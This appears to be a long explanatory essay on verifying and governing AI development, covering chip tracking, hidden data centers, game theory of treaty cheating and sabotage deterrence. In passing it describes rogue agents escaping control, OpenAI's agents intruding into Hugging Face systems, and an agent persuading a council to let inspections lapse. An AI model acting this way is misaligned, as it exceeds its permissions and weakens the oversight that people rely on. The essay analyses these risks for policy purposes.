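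AI chips are harder to verify than warheads in one respect, because the same chip can be used for permitted work, such as translating novels, and then for training a forbidden model. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. However, a large group of chips should be easier to detect than a stored warhead, which uses no electricity, because the chips use a great deal of it.

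### What states can check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what states do with thousands of AI chips over several months. States could begin with whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and their own intelligence agencies, none of which requires new technology. But these methods depend on people, and may fail if a government has only a few accomplices who are loyal and lie well.

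The other methods use security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all of these methods until researchers make substantial progress. Some of the equipment does not exist yet. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but offers only a schematic design.

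Power meters look more promising. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter taking at least two readings a second can reveal this rhythm even when the operator claims only to be running finished models for users. Most attempts to hide the rhythm fail, and those that work slow the training or make it less effective.

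A long training run also gives inspectors many chances to detect it. The method examines readings in five-minute periods, or 288 a day. If disguised training had only a 2 percent chance of detection in each period, and the periods were independent, the chance of detecting it within a day would be 99.7 percent. In practice, the periods are not independent, because a disguise that works in one will probably work in the next. Some ordinary computing resembles training, so the method could also raise false alarms, which accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flagged one innocent period in a thousand, an innocent data center would have a 25 percent chance of a false alarm every day.

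Nobody can reliably predict when all this equipment will be ready. Engineers have to design it, test it against expert attacks, manufacture it and install it in working data centers, and states may have to replace insecure chips. As with the city's interceptors, AI will probably speed up the design more than the installation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that many ideal verification methods are not yet feasible, but argues that inspections inside data centers can often replace them. North and South could agree to such inspections now if they were willing to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable machines. If they wait for equipment that protects their secrets better, they may use up much of the head start.

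### Finding hidden data centers

Even a perfect inspection of South's largest data center would not reveal a secret one to North. The best way to prevent secret data centers is to track new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three companies make the special memory AI chips need. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data center.

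Chips already sold are harder to find. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Those missing chips would be about one in twenty, compared with one battery pack in a thousand in the factory example, and would be enough for a hundred hidden data centers with 10,000 chips each.

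How easily inspectors could find those data centers depends mainly on their size:

| Computing power, in H100 chips | Electricity | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that looks too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

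In one test on satellite images, a program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide these data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hid its chips, inspectors could not rule out a secret data center with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

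An ordinary-looking industrial building would probably be an easier place to hide AI chips than somewhere more exotic. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle train a large model under the sea, but that repairs would be extremely difficult. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers small groups of chips inside factories and other sites that already use a lot of electricity. A group of 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 megawatts, and the United States probably has fewer than a thousand sites where that would be less than a fifth of the site's total power use.

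Suppose a thousand sites could be hiding chips, and inspectors choose which to visit at random and always recognize any chips there. If ten sites hide chips, the inspectors need about 260 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those sites. If 50 sites hide chips, the inspectors need only 57 visits. A state that divides a training run among more sites makes each site harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one, and a high risk of discovery may deter it from trying.

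This advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient. If the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in three and a half years, too few for satellites to detect reliably. A run that needed only 100 chips could fit in an ordinary commercial building, and inspectors would have millions of those to search.

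Governments might then try to watch researchers instead of buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research and lists loss of privacy among their drawbacks. This surveillance is much closer to the Panopticon than counting chips is. Drexler's plan may avoid the need for it if the defenses can tolerate some hidden chips, just as the city could tolerate some missing battery packs. But the defenders would need to know how much damage an agent could do with the chips they hadn't found, and that potential damage would grow every year.

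### Who controls the monitors?

Structured transparency enforces whatever rules its designers choose. Trask and colleagues admit that someone could use these tools to manipulate people while keeping their data perfectly encrypted, and say that one must always ask of an ideal arrangement, "ideal for whom?" Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees of both liberty and safety. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. But oversight may be lacking because the people who run surveillance systems do not want it.

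Bostrom and Drexler both suggest that several independent parties should have to approve sensitive uses. Suppose five people hold keys to the city's sealed computer, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable on a given day. If all five must agree, the city cannot use the computer on 41 percent of days, which could be fatal in an emergency. If any three are enough, the figure falls to about 1 percent, but three corrupt keyholders could then open everyone's records. The keyholders also have to be independent, which they are not if the mayor appoints all five.

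A large AI training run could be made to require cryptographic signatures from several countries before it starts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype of such a system exists and that designers still have to decide what happens when a country does not respond. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with monitoring equipment that can also enforce the rules, since whoever controls it might be able to shut down a rival's data centers.

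Permissions are also harder to revoke in practice than on paper. The council can stop an agency from collecting more data but cannot be sure of recovering copies the agency has already made. The longer the city relies on the monitors, the more dangerous it seems to switch them off. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that an architecture of surveillance, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle". States, however, can revoke permission too easily. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the United States could not make it readmit inspectors.

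At home, the city can reduce the danger by installing equipment that physically cannot collect more data than needed. A power meter at a data center cannot record conversations, no matter who is in government. The sealed computer in Drexler's toolkit is riskier because it already reads every company's records, and only its rules prevent it from revealing them. The city should use it only where meters and counts are not enough.

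The council could also let every surveillance permission expire after a year unless it votes to renew it. Surveillance would then end by default, unlike the interceptors, which the council might require two votes to dismantle. But the interceptors depend on the inspectors' estimates of how many drones to expect. An agent that could not persuade the council to scrap the interceptors might find it easier to persuade it to let the inspections lapse.

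## Cooperation needed among states and companies

Suppose that 20 developers could each build a dangerous agent, and all but one accept inspections. The one that refuses can defeat an effort to prevent every rogue agent, but the other 19 may be enough to withstand the few agents that get loose.

### Preventing every rogue agent or withstanding a few

Suppose each of the 20 developers has a 5 percent chance per year of losing control of such an agent. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64 percent. If 19 developers eliminate the risk completely and the twentieth carries on as before, the chance falls to 5 percent a year, which is still 40 percent over ten years.

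Drexler's plan allows for some agents getting loose, so it depends on how the defenders' resources compare with the agent's. Suppose the defenders need m times the agent's resources, and the agent could seize everything that belongs to countries and companies outside the agreement. Then:

members' share of the world's resources ≥ m / (m + 1)

In the earlier example of a thousand cities, the defenders needed five times the agent's budget if the agent had to capture 100 cities at once to win, and 500 times if one city was enough. The defenders therefore need 83 percent of the world's resources in the first case and 99.8 percent in the second, which in practice requires nearly everyone to cooperate. Broad but incomplete cooperation is enough only if the agent can capture a few cities without winning.

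The formula is too pessimistic about how much a rogue agent could seize, which is unlikely to be even a hundredth of what nonmembers own, and too optimistic about how much members would spend on defense, which might be only a hundredth of their own resources. If both fractions are a hundredth, the two errors cancel out.

A few rich countries and companies could supply most of the 83 percent. For some tasks, however, it matters more who takes part than how much they own:

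| Task | Who has to take part | What one holdout can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a software repair | One capable team | Very little |
| Installing the repair | Each computer's owner | Leave its own computers open to an agent |
| Tracking new AI chips | The few companies that make them | Supply a hidden data center |
| Screening DNA orders | Every seller | Sell to the attacker |

DNA screening needs almost complete participation, even in a plan that tolerates a few rogue agents, unless respirators and clean air can make up for gaps in screening. Software repair needs much less participation, and a company that installs repairs protects itself even if its competitors don't.

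### When a developer publishes its model

Only a few companies lead in AI, so an agreement among them is comparatively easy to reach. It is also temporary, because other companies will develop similar models later. How much later depends largely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training). Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the model after that, even if its developer later signs an agreement.

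The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An agreement that binds only the developers of closed models may therefore gain only a few months. If the same lag applied to METR's time horizons, which double every 3.6 months, the best closed agents could handle tasks about two to four times as long as an agent running on an open model could. Defenders' AI would be better than such an agent, but not overwhelmingly, so they would also need to outnumber it.

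Releasing a model for anyone to download makes it nearly impossible to prevent every rogue agent, because thousands of people get the model and all of them would have to behave well. This is less serious for defenders who expect some rogue agents, since whoever downloads the model still has to pay for computers to run it. Defenders can download it too, as Hugging Face did when it used a Chinese model to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

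Developers might more easily agree to delay releases than to give them up, and the delay would give defenders time to prepare. As a step in this direction, a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The median time to repair a flaw that attackers are known to use is 43 days, so even if the operators found every flaw on the first day, more than half of the flaws could still be unrepaired when the model was released.

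### A five-point temptation

Rival states have a further reason to hesitate, because each might hope to dominate the other. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler represents their choice with a stylized payoff matrix. Here it is for North and South, the two countries in the missile example, with North's payoff first:

| | South cooperates | South seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
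| **North seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks stand for an arms race that either country might win or lose. Drexler argues that states would choose mutual cooperation if they had mutual confidence and made informed, rational choices. In his view, they don't because they think strong mutual defense is impossible. Since neither will accept subordination, only the arms race seems realistic to them.

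His numbers don't support the claim about confidence. If North is certain that South will cooperate, it gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. If North expects South to seek domination, cooperating gives it −100, and joining an arms race can't be worse. Whatever North expects, it does at least as well by seeking domination, and the same is true of South. If an arms race is worth zero on average, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

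Drexler is right that both countries have a strong reason to sign an agreement. If the alternative is a race worth zero on average, North should sign even if it thinks South has a 48 percent chance of cheating successfully. The difficulty is getting them to keep it. Rivals often keep their bargains because a cheater will have to deal with its victim again, but a country that achieves domination no longer has to worry about that.

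Inspections can remove the temptation. Let p be the chance that South detects North's cheating in time to stop it, and suppose that North then gets 0. Then:

North's expected return from cheating = 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p

This is less than 95 when p is greater than 5 percent. On Drexler's figures, even rather poor inspectors would make cheating a bad bet.

The threshold is so low because Drexler puts domination only five points above cooperation. He expects advanced AI to make everyone so rich that conquest would add little. But he concedes that the figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of reclaiming sacred soil. Changing the figures changes the result a great deal:

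| Value of domination | Value if the attempt fails | Detection needed to make cheating a bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | More than 5% |
| 100 | 90 | More than 50% |
| 100 | 95 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 200 | 0 | More than 52.5% |

In the third row, South catches North breaking the agreement and then lets it return without a penalty. North loses nothing by trying, so an agreement needs a penalty as well as inspectors. In the last row, North's leaders want domination twice as much as Drexler assumes, and the inspectors have to be ten times as good.

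Detection good enough to deter cheating may still be far too weak to stop it. If p is just above 5 percent, a North that calculates correctly will keep the agreement, but if it cheats anyway, it will succeed about 95 percent of the time. Governments do miscalculate, as Europe's did in 1914. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that some government will try for domination in the next decade, regardless of the chance of detection. The chance that a government tries and succeeds is then 9.5 percent with 5 percent detection, but 1 percent with 90 percent detection.

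Deterrence may not work at all on a rogue agent. If its owner will shut it down anyway, the agent, like North in the third row, loses nothing when an attempt fails. The inspectors and interceptors therefore have to be able to stop such an agent's attempt.

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

Suppose North has concluded that strong defenses could keep both countries safe, while South's generals still plan to win the arms race. Drexler advises North to use "coercive cooperation", or pressure that moves a rival toward an arrangement that benefits both. South's leaders may not know such defenses are possible, its military is organized around winning, and its diplomats fear North will exploit any concession. North can work on all three obstacles by publishing designs and verification methods that South's experts can check for themselves, and by adding ordinary diplomatic pressure. Drexler expects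 some officials in South to agree with North already, so he advises against a visibly confrontational approach.

He would also redirect the arms race toward defense rather than stop it. South's weapons makers and intelligence agencies would get new work building and checking defensive systems, so they would have less reason to oppose the agreement. But a factory that can switch from missiles to interceptors can probably switch back, which would help a country that wanted to cheat.

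Drexler uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats. If one country, North, tells another, South, that it will defend its own cities against an attack, it is giving a warning. South has no reason to doubt this, because North would want to defend its cities anyway. If North promises to cut off all trade unless South signs an agreement, it is making a threat. South may well suspect a bluff, because cutting off trade would ruin many of North's own companies. Drexler prefers warnings, and his main one is that an uncontrolled AI arms race could destroy either country, whatever anyone intends. He thinks such a warning is more credible and less provocative than a threat.

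It may also be less effective. The race endangers North as much as South, so South could accept a warning that the race is a gamble and still wait for North to make the concessions. If South's leaders think they are ahead, the warning may not persuade them.

Drexler's argument about refusal is more dangerous. He argues that if South understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, its refusal is a sign of potential hostile intent, and North would naturally step up its military preparations. But North cannot easily tell whether South is hostile or merely unconvinced. South might doubt that the inspectors' sealed machine is honest, or remember that North's first 300 interceptors would be most useful after a surprise attack. If North responds to these doubts by arming, it will confirm them and continue the security dilemma that the agreement was supposed to end.

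It is also unclear who decides what benefits both countries. North's idea of a fair agreement may be one that preserves North's lead. Drexler welcomes similar pressure from South in return, which is fair, but two countries that press each other to accept different "win-win" plans are engaged in ordinary hard bargaining.

The half of the idea that relies on persuasion is still worth adopting. Publishing a defensive design takes few resources, threatens nobody, and could correct a mistake about what is possible. But it cannot remove the five-point temptation to cheat, because even if South fully believed in mutual defense, it would still gain by cheating if nobody could detect it.

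### Agreements and laws in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

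The accord at first had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

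All six companies are American, so the accord does not bind the Chinese developers of open models. It also covers each company's own models, whereas under Drexler's plan companies and states would also have to build defenses for everyone else.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the two released earlier.

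Suppose Congress passes the bill and the first audits take place 18 months from now. At the current doubling time, AI agents would by then be able to finish tasks 32 times as long as they can now. American audit rules also can't stop a company abroad from publishing a model.

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal risk. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies for violating antitrust law. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself.

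Unfortunately, it is harder for a company to slow down alone. The lawsuit itself cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between companies or at least enable them. The law may leave companies more room to share software repairs, as the partners in Project Glasswing do, than to agree on a delay, because sharing repairs withholds nothing from customers.

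The United States and China have agreed on less, but their agreement deals more directly with rogue agents. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House's fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

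Such a channel could still be very useful, and players in RAND's exercises asked for one. A country that has lost control of an agent has a good reason to tell its rival, which might otherwise think the country itself was behind the agent's attacks. But it may also keep quiet out of embarrassment or because it hopes to catch the agent first. The channel does not help detect cheating, since it carries only what each government chooses to report.

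The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement seems compatible with Drexler's interceptors, but the governments would have to decide whether setting the firing rules in advance counts as human involvement.

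A wider agreement seems unlikely soon. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI. EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

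In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

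## Using a temporary lead to build a security regime

The head start in Drexler's argument is the whole world's lead over a dangerous agent. This is different from a technological lead over China, which Bessent called America's best defense. A country could be two years ahead of its rival and still have no head start, because its own best model might escape next week.

A country that is far ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead and use the time to build interceptors and repair software. It could also use its position to found a security regime, a lasting set of rules, inspections and enforcement that several states accept for their mutual safety. But competing for a lead can shorten the time available to prepare. Suppose a dangerous agent is 24 months away and the city's interceptors take 12 months to install. If North and South race each other and bring the agent 14 months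 closer, only 10 months remain, and neither can finish. Drexler assumes that nobody opposes the preparation, but a lead gives rivals a reason to oppose it. If South fears that North's lead will soon be permanent, it may attack the data centers that run North's defensive services.

### How long are the leads?

Every model to lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap may now be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

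Other figures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These percentages are compatible with a lead of several months. If the best American model scores 150 on some index, the best Chinese model scores 146, and the top score rises by 15 points a year, the gap is 2.7 percent, which is more than three months of progress. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile", which fits both kinds of figure.

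One company's lead over the next can disappear with a single release. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the trend on Epoch AI's index in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead of it in December. Google DeepMind has ranged from half a month ahead of the trend to seven months behind. Neither company could count on keeping a lead for the year that the city needs.

A country that wants to use its lead for defense also has to know how fast the lead would shrink if it slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this argument, and divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Suppose the United States halves its pace. If Chinese developers keep theirs, a seven-month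 lead lasts 14 months, barely long enough to install the interceptors. If they can manage only three quarters of their present pace without American help, it lasts 28 months.

### The entente and its offer

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, proposes a way to use a lead in AI, which he calls an entente. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the same offer and giving up the competition. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

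Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracies need the lead because only a country with comparably powerful AI could defend itself against another country's AI. This applies Drexler's point about peers to states. But each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader's advantage might grow until nobody could catch up, and Amodei wants to prevent an authoritarian government from ever gaining such a lead. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect everyone else, because powerful AI might locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He thinks withholding chips from China may be the most important single measure, since China is several years behind in mass-producing the best ones. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) had also urged the United States to secure a democratic advantage with its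 allies.

The offer may not look generous to a rival's leaders, who would gain wealth but might lose power, since the coalition aims to promote democracy. Amodei also wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and one sympathetic article is titled *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see the bargain as a plan to remove them, and would then refuse it for as long as they had any chance of catching up. Amodei ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors whose use of AI worries him, so the magazine Current Affairs is a little unfair when it calls his division into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". But the coalition could achieve more by limiting its demands, because a government that would never hold free elections might still accept inspectors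 in its data centers.

### A race that both sides could lose

Tegmark rejects the entente for a different reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will race too.
2. Both will neglect safety in order to win.
3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it.
4. Therefore, the winner will probably lose control of what it builds, and both sides will lose.

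He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser. The third premise is the most controversial. The break-in at Hugging Face gives it some support, although OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. Amodei agrees that losing control is a real risk, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable.

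A reader of Tegmark's essay replied that the choice depends on whether losing control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose that racing raises the coalition's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, but that the hurry raises the winner's chance of losing control from 10 to 40 percent. The coalition then finishes first and keeps control 45 percent of the time without racing (0.5 × 0.9) and 48 percent of the time with it (0.8 × 0.6). Racing makes this outcome slightly more likely, but also quadruples the chance that nobody is in control. If losing control would be much worse than a rival's victory, the coalition should not race.

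In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. They contrast this with the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton considered acceptable for the first atomic test.

Tegmark proposes that countries go ahead with "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until its developers could show quantitatively that they could control it. The United States and China would adopt such standards to protect themselves, then press other countries to follow. Tool AI resembles Drexler's services, but Tegmark requires it to be controllable rather than bounded, so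 a controllable agent with broad goals would qualify.

Other readers objected that a good enough tool can help someone build an AI that is not a tool, as the hobbyist's planning service did. Tegmark answered that the standards would have to ban unrestricted assistants as well. Hendrycks and colleagues object to voluntary halts in general, because militaries want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the halt, and each side would fear that the other was working in secret. Tegmark can reply that a government has no reason to continue secretly if it believes it is in a suicide race. This is correct, but it answers the objection only if both governments believe they are in one.

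The two positions have moved closer since 2024. In September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Gaining a lead and then using it for safety differs from the race to the finish that Tegmark describes, but a coalition would still have to move quite fast to gain that lead.

### Compete now, switch later

Drexler thinks it would be unrealistic to ask governments to reverse their present policies. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he proposes that they prepare to switch to a joint defensive posture "late in the game, but before a crisis". He sketches four stages:

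1. Preparing the ground: analysts study AI-enabled defenses and the history of arms control, experts from rival countries hold unofficial talks, and AI systems help to draft detailed plans.
2. The tipping point: growing uncertainty forces governments to reconsider their strategies. They negotiate on the basis of the earlier talks, and military establishments accept new work in building defenses.
3. Strategic transformation: verification lets each side take steps that reassure the other, and rapid production lets both change their forces together.
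4. A new equilibrium: the great powers stay independent and still quarrel, but strong defenses keep the quarrels from threatening anyone's existence.

Uncertainty would drive the switch. No government can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or who would win a war in which both sides' AI kept adapting. Drexler expects this to remain true for a long time, so he thinks governments will feel growing pressure to look for a safer option than trying to win.

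Governments would have to switch to cooperation before any of them was sure of winning. Drexler warns that if one power became confident of a decisive advantage, an adversary might see a threat to its existence and strike first. The confident power would also have the least reason to share. Governments may be frightened and uncertain enough to cooperate for only a short period, and they act slowly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

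Even a prompt switch could come too late for the city, because its interceptors take a year to install. Drexler estimates that advanced AI could cut the time needed to change military forces from decades to years, and perhaps to months. If the change takes years, governments would have to start installing some of the defenses while the competition continues.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a rival would wait for an offer. Suppose North starts a huge project to build superintelligence. The result would endanger South whether North lost control of it or kept control and could use it against South. South therefore does better to wreck the project before it succeeds. North can foresee this, so it has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear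 power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

South could begin gently and go further if it had to:

| Step | What South might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read the developers' messages |
| Covert sabotage | Spoil a training run, or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data center's power |
| Physical attack | Fire missiles at the data center or its power plant |
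| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage is hard to recognize because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Missiles are hard to stop, and building a large data center underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. North's rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers and needs no treaty. To keep it stable, they would have states explain in advance what they will attack and why, build data centers far from cities, and admit inspectors so that nobody bombs a data center used for an ordinary chatbot. They hope the standoff will end in better relations, with several states jointly supervising a slow, cautious program of automated AI research.

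One difficulty is deciding when to act. A company can automate its research one task at a time, and no particular task makes the project a bid for dominance, so there is no single event to respond to, as there is with a missile launch. Acting early means attacking harmless work, but South may be too late if it waits for proof.

Sabotage also has to succeed before North completes its project, whereas nuclear retaliation deters even though it comes after an attack. If South has an 80 percent chance of noticing North's project in time and a 70 percent chance of stopping a project it has noticed, North still succeeds 44 percent of the time, and South may then be unable to retaliate. A failed training run delays North by some months, after which it can repair the fault and try again. South would have to keep succeeding, and each failure would tempt it to fire missiles, which is dangerous against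 a nuclear power.

The most serious difficulty for Drexler's plan is that MAIM depends on data centers staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. They recommend security that keeps out well-financed terrorists but not the best hackers of the strongest states, so a rogue agent with the same skills as those hackers could also get in. If defenders instead proved their software correct and surrounded their data centers with interceptors, they would be safer from the agent, but South would lose its means of stopping North. States would therefore have to put inspections in place before strong defenses removed the threat of sabotage.

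### Four years with the only bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it tried to turn that lead into a security regime. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

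The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bombs first and controls later, and it would not give up its veto. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) points to the Soviet refusal of strict monitoring and sanctions. To Soviet leaders, the American plan meant admitting foreign inspectors while only the United States kept bombs. Waiting seemed better, since Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb with help from spies inside the American project. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

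A simple calculation shows why a temporary lead is weak in negotiations. Suppose a country that is behind values eventual equality at 100 and the leader's offer at 60, and gets nothing if the leader defeats it before it catches up. If q is the chance of such a defeat, then:

value of waiting = 100 × (1 − q)

The country should refuse the offer unless q is above 40 percent. In 1946 the United States had only a few bombs and little wish for another war, although some people considered one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Stalin could safely wait for years, while a country seven months behind in AI may have to wait only months.

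A runaway advantage in AI would raise q and make the offer more attractive, but it would also give the rival a stronger reason to sabotage the leader. The leader can avoid some of this danger by improving the offer instead. If the offer is worth 90, the rival should accept it once q exceeds 10 percent. This is an argument for Amodei's promise to share the benefits, and against requiring a change of government in return.

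The steps would also have to come in a different order. North and South could admit inspectors and give up weapons in matched stages, so that neither was left vulnerable while the other kept all its weapons. Sealed inspection machines might make inspection easier to accept than it was in 1946, if engineers can build ones that both sides trust.

The nuclear rules that states eventually accepted were less ambitious than Baruch's. A few countries kept their weapons, and others agreed to do without them, sometimes in return for security guarantees. Trager favors a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, arguing that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". For AI, the United States and China might both keep their strongest services and work together to prevent their spread. That would give both countries a reason to support the rules, but it would not protect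 the world from an agent that escaped from either country. It might also take too long. The Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb.

### Can a leader bind itself?

An offer worth 90 is worth much less if the leader can take it back. The leader can break its promises more easily as it grows stronger, so its rivals will want assurances that don't depend on its good intentions.

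Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly commit, perhaps in their corporate rules, not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or manipulate public opinion through their products. He would ban democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, by amending the constitution if necessary. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might oversee these weapons.

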